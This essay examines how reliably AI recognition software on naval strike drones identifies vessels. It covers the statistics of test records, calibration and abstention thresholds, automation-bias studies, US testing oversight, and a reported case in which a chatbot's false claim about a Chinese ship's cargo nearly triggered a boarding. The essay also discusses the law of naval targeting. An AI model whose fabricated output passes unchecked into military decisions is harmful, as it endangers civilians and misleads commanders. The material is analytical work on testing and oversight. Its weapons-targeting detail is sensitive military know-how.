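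The announcement does not disclose who or what selected the target, or whether an operator steered the boats in the last stretch. Barrett (2026), in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*, quotes the manufacturer's description of the Corsair's "embedded AI stack", but nothing in the article shows that the AI chose anything. People probably picked the pier in advance from intelligence, as they would for a cruise missile. Because a pier does not move, the boats could have reached it by satellite navigation. An operator could also have steered them remotely, or they could have used a camera to track the gantry.

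The strike therefore tested navigation and the warhead, perhaps not very severely. The Maritime Executive infers from the daylight timing that the port's defences against boats were already weak. gCaptain reports that American aircraft, ships and aerial drones struck air defences, coastal radars and small boats in the same wave. The Corsair's other well-known success, the rescue of two helicopter pilots off Oman in June, was also a navigation task, since the boat travelled to the survivors and they climbed aboard.

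Five days after Bandar Abbas, during the RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific, a Navy unit sent an explosive boat into the side of the Peleliu, a retired amphibious assault ship. The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which BlackSea builds. It left a large hole at the waterline, and a second GARC filmed the hit. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) does not explain how the unit steered or aimed the boat.

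This was mainly a test of the warhead. The organisers had chosen the target, a hulk about 250 metres long that could not manoeuvre or shoot. They probably also tried to keep other ships out of the area, but this does not always work. In 1988, a missile hit the freighter Jag Vivek during an exercise.

In 1944 and 1945, the United States developed a radio-controlled explosive boat under the name Project Campbell. According to The Maritime Executive, its first test charge tore a 2,400-square-foot hole in a retired freighter and sank it in two minutes. The boat had no recognition software. A modern boat could also hit a hulk without such software, so a hit of this kind isn't evidence that the software works.

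### Ukraine's remotely controlled boats

Ukraine has by far the longest combat record with sea drones, which have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, according to the Reuters article in TRT World. The article describes them as "primarily remote-controlled" and costing close to $250,000 each, whereas the United States wants boats that move in swarms without human command and may cost a few million dollars apiece. When an operator steers a boat by its camera, the operator recognises the ship, so the sinkings are very weak evidence that automatic recognition works, although they are strong evidence for the effectiveness of cheap boats with good radio links and skilled pilots.

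The best-documented AI targeting in Ukraine is on aerial drones. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that drones' recognition software once locked on to targets at 300 metres and now does so in combat at about one kilometre on average, and at up to two in the best conditions. Autonomous navigation, including on the last stretch to the target, raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

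These figures are impressive, but they measure whether a drone reached its target, not whether the target was correctly identified. If a person pointed a drone at the wrong vehicle and the drone hit it, that would count as a success. Ukrainian forces also count a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Much of the gain comes from no longer needing a highly skilled pilot or a radio link that the enemy can jam. The figures also come from people who build, buy or use the drones, and CSIS does not describe a controlled comparison.

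CSIS found that people still make the engagement decisions, and it lists extending AI-enabled autonomy to ground, sea and undersea craft among the main challenges ahead. The distances do not carry over directly to the sea. A frigate is visible from farther away than a tank because it is far larger, but a camera on a small boat sits close to the water and pitches with every wave.

Even among aerial drones, the software was rare at the time of the study. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Some Ukrainian sea drones may now carry similar software. Their success rate would be evidence of the software's reliability only if there were also a record of which attacks used it, what else was nearby, and whether a person had already marked the ship.

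### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A high failure rate makes a long run of successes unlikely. Statisticians take as the 95 percent upper bound the value of *p* at which the chance of such a run has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

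The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good for about 30 trials or more. The table gives exact values and shows how much a single failure raises the bound.

| Independent trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Even if all three Corsairs at Bandar Abbas worked as they should, their record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent, because a system that fails that often would still get through three trials about one time in 20. The true failure rate may be close to zero. The three boats also shared a design, a port and a day, so they provide even less evidence than three independent trials would.

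The upper bound on the error rate is higher for recognition. It stays at 100 percent because neither Bandar Abbas nor RIMPAC tested how often the software picks the wrong vessel. A trial counts only if the system had a chance to make the error in question, and a boat sent to a pier or a lone hulk has no other vessel to confuse with its target.

A demanding test can also reject a good system. Suppose a navy accepts software only after 300 trials without an error, and a supplier's software has a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted level. Its chance of passing is 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or 22 percent. The navy could allow one error and extend the test to about 470 trials, which would give good software a better chance and still keep the upper bound on the error rate at 1 percent. But more trials cost more money, and a navy in a hurry will be tempted to lower the standard.

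Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on how many vessels the craft encounters. If it encounters 200 harmless boats on each patrol and the navy would tolerate one wrongful attack in 100 patrols, the software can make only one such error in 20,000 encounters. The navy would need about 60,000 encounters without a mistake to demonstrate that rate by live trials alone. At 50 encounters a day, that would take 1,200 days at sea.

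If a person checks every alarm, the software doesn't need to be as reliable, to the extent that the person catches its mistakes. Without that check, live trials alone can almost never show that a weapon is safe among dense civilian traffic, so the navy also has to use simulation, recorded images and limits on where the weapon may operate.

### Trials that repeat each other

The calculations so far are valid only if trials are independent, and trials at sea seldom are. Bad light can affect every encounter on a given day, so errors can cluster strongly. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, software recognised a boat almost every time on one day and about half the time on another. Filming only on the good day would have produced nearly a thousand images and a very misleading result.

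Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *m* is the number of trials in each group, such as a day, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Suppose a navy collects 300 clean encounters over ten days, 30 a day, and *ρ* is 0.2. The divisor is 6.8, so the 300 encounters are worth about 44 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to nearly 7. This is only a rough guide, since a record without failures contains no information about *ρ*, which has to come from other tests. But it shows why ten more days in different weather would add more evidence than another 300 encounters in the same ten days.

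### New software and new waters

A test record describes only the software version that was tested. When engineers retrain a network on new pictures, they change many of its connection strengths, and the new version may fail on vessels that the old one recognised. On the strictest view, testers must then start counting error-free trials again from zero.

That view is too pessimistic, because engineers can run both versions on the same recordings. Every mistake by the new version is either a mistake the old one also made or a case in which the two disagree, so

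error rate of new version ≤ error rate of old version + rate of disagreement

If the old version is wrong in at most 1 percent of encounters and the new version disagrees with it in 2 percent, the new version is wrong in at most about 3 percent. People can then tighten this estimate by reviewing the disagreements one by one, which is far less work than repeating the sea trials.

But recordings can't show where a boat would have steered or pointed its camera if the software had first identified an object differently. They also become less useful as a test when engineers keep adjusting the software to do well on the same set, because it ends up fitted to those recordings. And they include only disguises that somebody has already filmed.

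A navy could avoid the problem by freezing the software, but then opponents would have time to learn its weaknesses. CSIS reports that Ukrainian recognition models need constant updates from the battlefield because the enemy keeps changing how it hides. It describes small models that are trained on small datasets and can be retrained quickly. In a war, a version of the software may no longer work by the time it has a long test record.

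A trial record is weaker evidence in different waters, even if the software stays the same. Suppose 30 of the 300 clean trials took place in crowded harbours and the other 270 in open sea. The bound is 1 percent overall but 9.5 percent for harbours, and a commander who sends the craft into a harbour should use the second figure. If the navy wants a 1 percent bound for every combination of day or night, calm or rough water, and open or crowded sea, it needs 300 clean trials for each of the eight combinations, or 2,400 in total. Even all these trials may be weak evidence for a coast with local boat types that are new to the software.

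An opponent makes this harder still, because the failure rate in a test is an average over conditions that the testers chose. If the software fails in 1 percent of test encounters, all of them with boats that carry tall cargo, the enemy can load every boat with tall cargo. Random trials are a poor way to find such a weakness, so a navy would also need a team that looks for inputs that fool the software. A long record without failures is weak evidence of safety unless that team has tried hard and failed.

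### What testers and auditors reported

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees realistic testing of major weapons and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 173 systems under its oversight, including a small uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a mine-hunting USV. It also lists 28 evaluations that DOT&E published between October 2024 and September 2025. None covers a USV, but one covers the MQ-4C Triton, a large uncrewed patrol aircraft.

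The year before, the office had commented on a long-range USV prototype for the Marine Corps. Defense Daily's *Marine Corps To Shift LRUSV To Major Capability Pathway in 2027* cites those comments. Future development of the prototype was to concentrate on gathering sensor data. A vessel can be on the oversight list without anyone having measured its recognition errors.

The report's general findings suggest how such a measurement might go wrong. DOT&E judged the testing behind 26 evaluations and found 16 adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. The reasons for the shortfalls included too little data and differences between the systems tested and those the forces received. For recognition software, an update between the trial and deployment could create such a difference. In ten of the 28 reports, the office lacked the data to fully judge whether a system was effective, suitable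 or survivable.

DOT&E rated four of 11 systems effective in combat conditions, or 36 percent, against 53 percent over the previous nine years. The drop could be due to chance. If the true share were still 53 percent, four or fewer of 11 systems would be rated effective about one time in five. The systems range from jammers to supply ships, so neither percentage predicts how a drone boat would perform.

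DOT&E's comments on artificial intelligence mostly describe what testers still need. It asks for staff skilled in software integration and data analysis, who can gather enough data to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also recommends synthetic ranges for autonomous systems, where engineers connect the real hardware or software to a simulated environment. These ranges could supply many of the encounters that live trials can't, but DOT&E insists that simulations be continually checked against physical tests. A simulation that omits the glare that blinds a camera at sea won't reveal that failure, however many times it is run.

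The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that realistic testing of Navy ships is often slow. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) cites the carrier Gerald R. Ford, whose initial operational testing ran from August 2022 to March 2025 but may not be complete until fiscal year 2027. When testing is slow, sailors may first learn a new ship's limits during exercises or deployments. GAO also found that the Navy had no coordinated plan for the digital test tools it says it needs, and the Navy agreed to make one. The audit covered crewed ships, but recognition software could go through dozens of versions in the time the Ford's testing has taken.

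GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a secret report from March 2025, covers uncrewed craft. Auditors interviewed more than 200 officials and found that decades of Navy research had produced few acquisition programmes. They blamed changing leadership, shifting priorities and an organisation built around traditional ships. GAO favours the commercial practice of releasing a product early and improving it in short cycles. It notes that more experiments are helping the Navy work out how to use the craft and what the craft need to be able to do. The public version gives no recognition error rates.

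Short development cycles are probably the right way to build such software, but they conflict with the need to test a fixed version over a long period. In experiments to find out what a boat is good for, operators sensibly change the settings whenever something goes wrong, which makes any count of its mistakes unreliable. The Navy could both experiment and measure errors if it kept every recording, labelled what it actually showed, and ran each new version against the whole collection before release.

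### The cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a cut of just over half. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a USNI News article that put the budget cut at 80 percent. Warren had asked Hegseth to reverse the decision, warning that it would cost service members' lives (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

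The cuts do not explain why DOT&E evaluated no USV that year, since 23 of its 28 reports date from May 2025 or earlier. The cuts are more likely to have an effect later. DOT&E plans to study which skills the Pentagon's testers lack after recent workforce reductions.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed the reorganisation and identified a gap that could matter for drone boats. GAO asks whether DOT&E needs an explicit requirement to oversee classified programmes and those on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which are not classed as major programmes. A small, cheap boat that the Navy buys quickly is less likely than a carrier to count as a major programme, though its software may have to make harder distinctions between vessels. DOT&E had already shortened its oversight list in 2025 for several reasons. GAO also asks whether the Pentagon needs its own repository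 for digital test data, which a contractor now manages. Testers could not rerun old encounters on new software without lasting access to such data.

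## How are errors noticed during a mission?

People notice errors during a mission when the software reports low confidence or when they compare its output with other evidence, but neither method is reliable. Software can give a wrong label a high confidence score, and an operator who receives only that label and a small picture has little to check it against. The check may also come late. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that US forces prepared to stop a Chinese ship in spring 2026 because of a false intelligence report written with the help of AI.

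### Confidence scores as a warning

An operator can treat a low confidence score as a sign that a label may be wrong, but only if the scores are calibrated. Engineers could test calibration by running the system on 1,000 vessels whose types they know and grouping the labels by score.

| Average score in the group | Labels | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 460 | 92% | 3 points |
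| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.60 | 200 | 90 | 45% | 15 points |

This software is overconfident, most of all about the vessels it finds hard. Engineers summarise the gaps as the expected calibration error, an average in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.075

On average, the scores are 7.5 percentage points too high. A common correction divides the network's raw numbers by a constant before turning them into scores. For the boat in the hypothetical strait, halving the raw numbers of 4, 2 and 1 lowers the "patrol boat" score from 0.84 to 0.63. "Patrol boat" still has the highest score, so the correction lowers the top score without making the software right more often. Engineers choose the constant that best fits their test images, and if those images show clear weather, the scores may be too high again in fog.

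### Declining to name a vessel

Software can also abstain, reporting a vessel without naming its type. If the software in the table labels all 1,000 vessels, it makes 240 mistakes, or 24 percent. If it labels only the top group, it makes 40 mistakes in 500, or 8 percent, and leaves the other 500 vessels to a person. Those 500 are the hard cases, so the person has more work when the pictures are poor. A craft with a jammed radio cannot pass hard cases to anyone, so it must either hold its fire or act on a doubtful label.

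The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a correct attack gains *G*, a wrong one costs *L*, and *p* is the probability that the label is right, an attack does more good than harm on average only if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If a wrong attack is 50 times as bad as a correct one is good, *p* must exceed 50/51, or about 98 percent, to justify an attack. Even in the table's top group, the label is right only 92 percent of the time, so this software should never attack on its label alone. Without correction, some vessels in that group may score 0.99 and appear to pass the threshold.

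### Unfamiliar objects

An unfamiliar vessel can score high because the usual conversion from raw numbers to scores uses only the differences between the raw numbers. Raw numbers of 1, −1 and −2 therefore produce the same scores as 4, 2 and 1, even though the lower numbers indicate that the picture matches every class weakly.

One remedy is to keep a measure of that size, such as the natural logarithm of the sum that the conversion uses:

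ln(*e*<sup>4</sup> + *e*<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>1</sup>) = 4.17

ln(*e*<sup>1</sup> + *e*<sup>−1</sup> + *e*<sup>−2</sup>) = 1.17

If nearly all familiar vessels come out above 3, the software can mark the vessel at 1.17 as unfamiliar, even though its score for "patrol boat" is 0.84. Other methods compare the network's internal representation of the picture with those of the training pictures and flag the picture if it is too far from all of them.

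Both methods make mistakes. A network sometimes produces large raw numbers for an object unlike anything in its training data. If engineers set the limit so that 1 percent of familiar vessels fall below it, the software will give about two false warnings each time it examines 200 ordinary boats in a strait. Neither method is likely to flag a fishing boat packed with explosives, because it looks like any other fishing boat, though a radar check of its movement might.

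### Watching for a decline

Recognition software that works well at the start of a deployment may become less accurate as the weather, the traffic or the paint on enemy ships changes. Crews seldom learn the true identity of every vessel they pass, so they can't count the errors directly. Engineers instead watch for indirect signs, such as falling confidence scores, an unusual mix of predicted classes, or operators correcting more labels.

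Suppose operators normally correct 5 of every 100 labels they check. If errors are independent, chance alone makes that number vary with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 2.2

A day with 12 corrections is more than three standard deviations above normal, so something has probably changed. In practice the limit has to be higher, because one odd-looking boat that stays in view all day can cause a dozen corrections by itself.

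Indirect signs can also fail to show a decline. Scores may stay high while the labels go wrong. If operators check only the vessels that the software flags as hostile, they learn how many alarms are false but not how many hostile boats it has labelled harmless. Checking a random sample of the unflagged boats would help little when hostile boats are rare. In the earlier example of a strait with one hostile boat among 200, software with 95 percent recall misses that boat only one time in 20, so the sample would almost never include a missed hostile boat. A navy would learn more by sending its own boats through the area disguised as targets and counting how many the software flags.

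### Retraining at sea

When accuracy declines, engineers can retrain the software on pictures from the new conditions. In the United States, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Navy set up Project AMMO to do this more quickly for underwater drones that search for mines. These drones use sonar, which forms images from sound, and engineers have to gather new images, retrain the recognition software and reinstall it. Mine hunting suits this method because many mines stay where they are. A diver or a second vehicle can return to the spot and identify the object, which gives engineers a correct label to train on. A patrol boat has usually left before anyone can return to check, so quick updates to mine-hunting software don't show that a navy could update ship recognition as quickly.

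Striveworks (2026), a Texas company that sells software for managing AI models, reported a Navy demonstration closer to this problem. The company claims its platform kept recognition software accurate on several vessels at once as conditions changed, delivered retrained models in a time "measured in hours", and moved models between vessels and sensors in various sea states. The software also tracked targets and estimated their distance with a single camera.

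This is a vendor's account, and it gives no error rates before or after retraining. It supports the claim that fast updates are technically possible, but not that they made the software's labels more accurate. Someone has to label the new pictures correctly within those hours. If the engineers let the software label its own training pictures, retraining may reinforce its mistakes. A crew in a hurry may also skip comparing the new version with the old one on recorded encounters.

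### How people respond to a machine's advice

A person who reviews the software's labels may tend to rely on them more than their accuracy justifies (automation bias) or to reject them without good reason (algorithm aversion).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people rely too much or too little on AI advice, in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from defined features of their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested and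 trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice should have contradicted them about half the time, so if they changed only when contradicted, they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. They gave way slightly more often in the harder rounds. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

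A changed answer could be a correction, because the advice was right about half the time. In practice, the participants also identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Trained ship-spotters would probably defer less readily than these untrained participants did.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Their statistical model estimates that the cadets followed the AI's advice 8.3 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the other group.

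Both figures probably understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because some participants were already wrong and had no correct answer to give up. During practice, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the comparison group 52 percent. If their first answers in the experiment were right as often, the cadets gave up about 11 percent of their correct answers after bad advice, and the comparison group about 35 percent.

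The gap between the groups may come from military training, from the cadets' greater skill at the task, or from the three years between the surveys, when AI tools became common. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it. The cadets also volunteered, and they are not experienced naval operators.

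Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias, but that number is doubtful. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, close to the 524 expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, so a cadet who rightly kept a correct answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice. Aversion can still be dangerous. According to the same paper, the crew of USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

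Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, but in only 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were following a description, although Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as well-judged trust. At sea, relying on a description helps if it is true for the waters where the software is operating, but does harm if "extensively tested" means tested in calm weather off California and the conditions are different.

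The experiments may also understate automation bias in daily use. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator often sees the label first and may never form an independent view. Ten rounds are also too few for anyone to get used to a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the three deaths in two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 partly to faults in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

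### Events that viewers overlook

The experiments on advice could measure only whether people followed a wrong recommendation. An operator can also miss something the software gives no warning about. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) studied this kind of failure in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, using surveillance video without AI. Their 171 participants included 84 soldiers who regularly watched security cameras and had an average of about 250 hours' experience.

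Each participant watched an alley and described any suspicious behaviour aloud. While four actors played out a quarrel, a drug deal and a bicycle theft, a woman appeared at the back for nine seconds. In one version she put down a suspicious parcel, and in the other she wore a pirate costume with a parrot on her shoulder. Afterwards, 66 percent of participants failed to report her. The figure was 55 percent for the parcel version and 79 percent for the pirate version. The soldiers' experience did not help them notice her. The spoken descriptions showed a similar pattern, so the participants had not just forgotten her. When the researchers asked 20 other people to look for her, all of them saw her.

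A bright box around one boat may similarly hold an operator's attention and make a second boat in the picture easier to miss. However, the staged scene was busier than most views of the sea, so the percentages don't apply directly.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated luggage search that Näsholm and colleagues cite, participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one bag in a hundred did. For an operator reviewing the software's labels, the targets are the wrong labels. If operators missed these at the same rates as the participants, they would overlook an average of 1.6 errors per 100 labels when 10 were wrong, and 0.3 when 1 was wrong. The software would make a tenth as many errors, but the number of unnoticed errors would fall only to about a fifth.

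Operators can also miss errors through change blindness, the failure to notice that a scene has changed after even a brief interruption of the view. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), a study of simulated drone control, lists it among the reasons commanders overlook information in front of them. For example, if spray hides a boat for a second and its box reappears on a similar boat beside it, an operator could miss the identity switch.

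Software can help operators notice errors by directing their attention. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) tested attention cues on people with military training in a simulated command task. Participants performed better with cues to more than one sense than with visual cues alone, but noticing events sooner did not make them decide sooner. The paper recommends that future software also suggest what to do. That might save time, but the operator would have another piece of machine advice to accept or question.

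### What a reviewer can check

An operator's ability to notice errors is limited first by time. If all eleven alarms from the strait with 200 boats arrive within five minutes, the operator has an average of 27 seconds to find and check the right picture for each one.

Cropping a picture saves radio capacity but removes evidence, which may include the nets behind a fishing boat or the second skiff beside it. Unless the distance is sent too, the picture doesn't show the vessel's size. Through the 2-degree lens described earlier, a 12-metre boat at four kilometres and a 24-metre boat at eight kilometres are both 55 pixels wide, so a reviewer who sees only the crop could mistake one for the other.

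An operator who receives only the label "patrol boat", without the image, can check only whether a patrol boat would plausibly be in that place. A wrong label then looks as clear as a right one, so operators may miss errors even if, as Striveworks claims, processed information is clearer to them than raw data.

In the aircraft experiment, participants could not verify the answer by eye when one of the three identifying features was hidden. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their count of automation bias because it would be unfair to blame participants for trusting the adviser. Operators at sea may have the same problem if the camera can't show the feature that separates two types of boat. They could still approve the identification, but they would have no way to check it.

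A better display would show the whole frame, the distance and earlier pictures of the same track, and would require the operator to name the vessel before seeing the software's label. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues supports designs that require people to verify an output independently. A navy could also measure how well its operators check labels by occasionally showing them a recorded encounter with a label known to be wrong. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. At sea, the system would have to block any real weapon from acting on the inserted recording.

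### The false report about a Chinese ship

The near-boarding of the Chinese ship shows how an error can go unnoticed after it leaves the analyst who made it, although the case involved text analysis, not image recognition. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how, during the war with Iran, a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot's answer combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

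The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. The report circulated, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that officials took this closer look only shortly before the planned boarding.

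These details all come from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force, so it is unclear whether existing rules failed or the analyst ignored them.

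The standard format probably made the error harder to notice, because readers were used to trusting reports that looked like this one. They apparently did not know at first that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. The report was well formed, so someone had to check whether the manifest and the intercepts supported its conclusion. The analyst was best placed to do this, but people who use chatbots spend less and less time checking the results, according to research at the Wharton business school described by Defense One (2026).

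Image labels can lose their origin as reports are passed on. Software on a drone labels a ship "missile boat" with a score of 0.60, and an officer writes "missile boat" in a summary without the score. If a second headquarters repeats the summary, the commander appears to have two sources, although the second adds no new evidence. A report should state which software or person made the identification, with what score, and where the original picture is.

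*AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, recounts that CNN's sources said comparable errors had occurred before and that the services have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. One of those sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces. People were able to stop this operation because a boarding takes hours to prepare, whereas a one-way attack craft may reach its target a few minutes after it reports a contact.

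### Misidentification by crews

Crews also misidentify contacts when no chatbot or camera network is involved. On 27 February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a US MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) relays a German report that the drone was flying without an active transponder, which would have identified it as friendly. The crew had asked nearby allies about the drone before firing, but this did not establish whose it was. Both missiles missed, and the drone continued its mission.

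In December of the same year, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. The jet was flying from the aircraft carrier that the cruiser was escorting. Both aviators ejected and survived.

These two cases don't show whether crews make more mistakes than software. Comparing them would require knowing how many contacts crews judged correctly, or testing people and software on the same contacts. Crews would still misidentify some contacts without recognition software, though, and a fair standard for the software is how well a trained crew does with the same information and time.

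Both errors were also noticed quickly because the aircraft belonged to an ally or to the same navy, and the owner knew its aircraft had been attacked. If a drone boat sinks a fishing boat far from shore and the operator's screen shows "patrol boat destroyed", the attacking side may have no reason to doubt it.

### Records of a mission

Investigators can find such an error later if the right records survive.

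| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Original frames, including those from before the alarm | Whether the label was right, and whether the track passed to another vessel |
| All scores, including those below the threshold | Whether the software missed a vessel or nearly chose another class |
| Model version and threshold settings | Whether other craft carry the same fault |
| Radar contacts and AIS messages | Whether the system attached a name to the wrong ship |
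| The operator's screen, commands and their times | What the person could see, and how long they had to decide |

The original frames are the most important of these. Without them, investigators have only the software's description of the vessel, which may be wrong. With the frames and the exact model version, engineers can rerun the encounter to see whether the error recurs, and test whether a different threshold or a later version would have prevented it. The version is harder to establish if engineers retrain the software every few hours, because two boats on the same patrol may carry different models. Striveworks claims that its platform keeps "full data lineage", a record of the data behind each model, which would help here.

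Storing the frames is easier than sending them. A thermal camera that records 640 by 512 pixels, at two bytes per pixel and 30 frames per second, produces about 20 megabytes a second, or 71 gigabytes an hour. An ordinary computer drive can hold a day of this footage, but sending a single uncompressed frame over a radio link of one megabit per second takes more than five seconds. Compression greatly shortens this time but loses some of the fine detail that investigators might need.

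A patrol vessel can bring its storage drive home, but a one-way attack craft usually destroys its drive when it strikes. The frames from the last seconds matter most because they would show whether the craft was still following the approved vessel, but an opponent is most likely to jam the radio then. The craft could send a small picture every second while the link lasts. It could also carry a recorder that floats free, as many merchant ships do, but that adds cost and weight, and the enemy might pick it up and study the software's data. A second craft can film the strike, as one did when the US Navy hit the hulk Peleliu in 2026. Its pictures can show which ship the boat struck, but not the software's label and score that led the boat there.

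## What must be verified before a vessel is attacked?

The people who plan, approve or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to make sure that the vessel is a military objective. Recognition software can help identify the type of vessel, but it can rarely establish whose ship it is, what it is doing, whether its crew has surrendered or whether it is in neutral waters. Any of these can decide whether the attack is lawful. The law sets no permitted error rate, so no one may skip a feasible check because the software scored well in tests.

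### Binding treaties and expert manuals

The rules of naval warfare are spread across several treaties and custom. Custom binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it covers here |
|---|---|---|
| London Procès-Verbal, 1936 | About 50 states, and others through custom | Sinking merchant ships |
| Second Geneva Convention, 1949 | Practically every state | Hospital ships, rescue craft, the shipwrecked |
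| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Its parties, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine but not the United States | Military objectives, precautions, weapons reviews |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | Its parties, which do not include the United States | Definition of a warship |
| San Remo Manual, 1994, and Newport Manual, 2023 | Nobody | Restatements of the law by experts |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | US forces, as policy | Autonomy in weapons |

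Additional Protocol I has the most detailed rules on attacks, but these apply at sea only when an attack may affect civilians on land. They may therefore not cover a strike on a freighter in mid-ocean, in which case lawyers have to rely on customary international law.

They usually look for that custom in the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, which legal and naval experts wrote in a personal capacity between 1988 and 1994. Most of its provisions state current law and a few develop it, according to its abstract in the Red Cross's law journal. A new group of experts is now drafting an update, in a project that began in 2019, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*.

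The Newport Manual, which a group of experts published through the US Naval War College, is meant to state only existing law. A lawyer who relies on it can reject a paragraph of the 1994 San Remo Manual as a proposal that states never accepted. The Newport Manual also covers uncrewed craft, which the San Remo Manual does not mention.

### Lawful targets and exempt vessels

Under paragraph 40 of the San Remo Manual, a ship is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy warship normally meets both conditions by its nature. A merchant ship is a civilian object unless its conduct or use makes it a military objective.

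Paragraph 47 then lists enemy vessels that are exempt from attack, including hospital ships, coastal rescue craft, passenger ships carrying only civilians, lifeboats, vessels that have surrendered, and small coastal fishing boats. A vessel is exempt only if it is innocently employed in its normal role, submits to inspection when required, and does not intentionally obstruct combatants.

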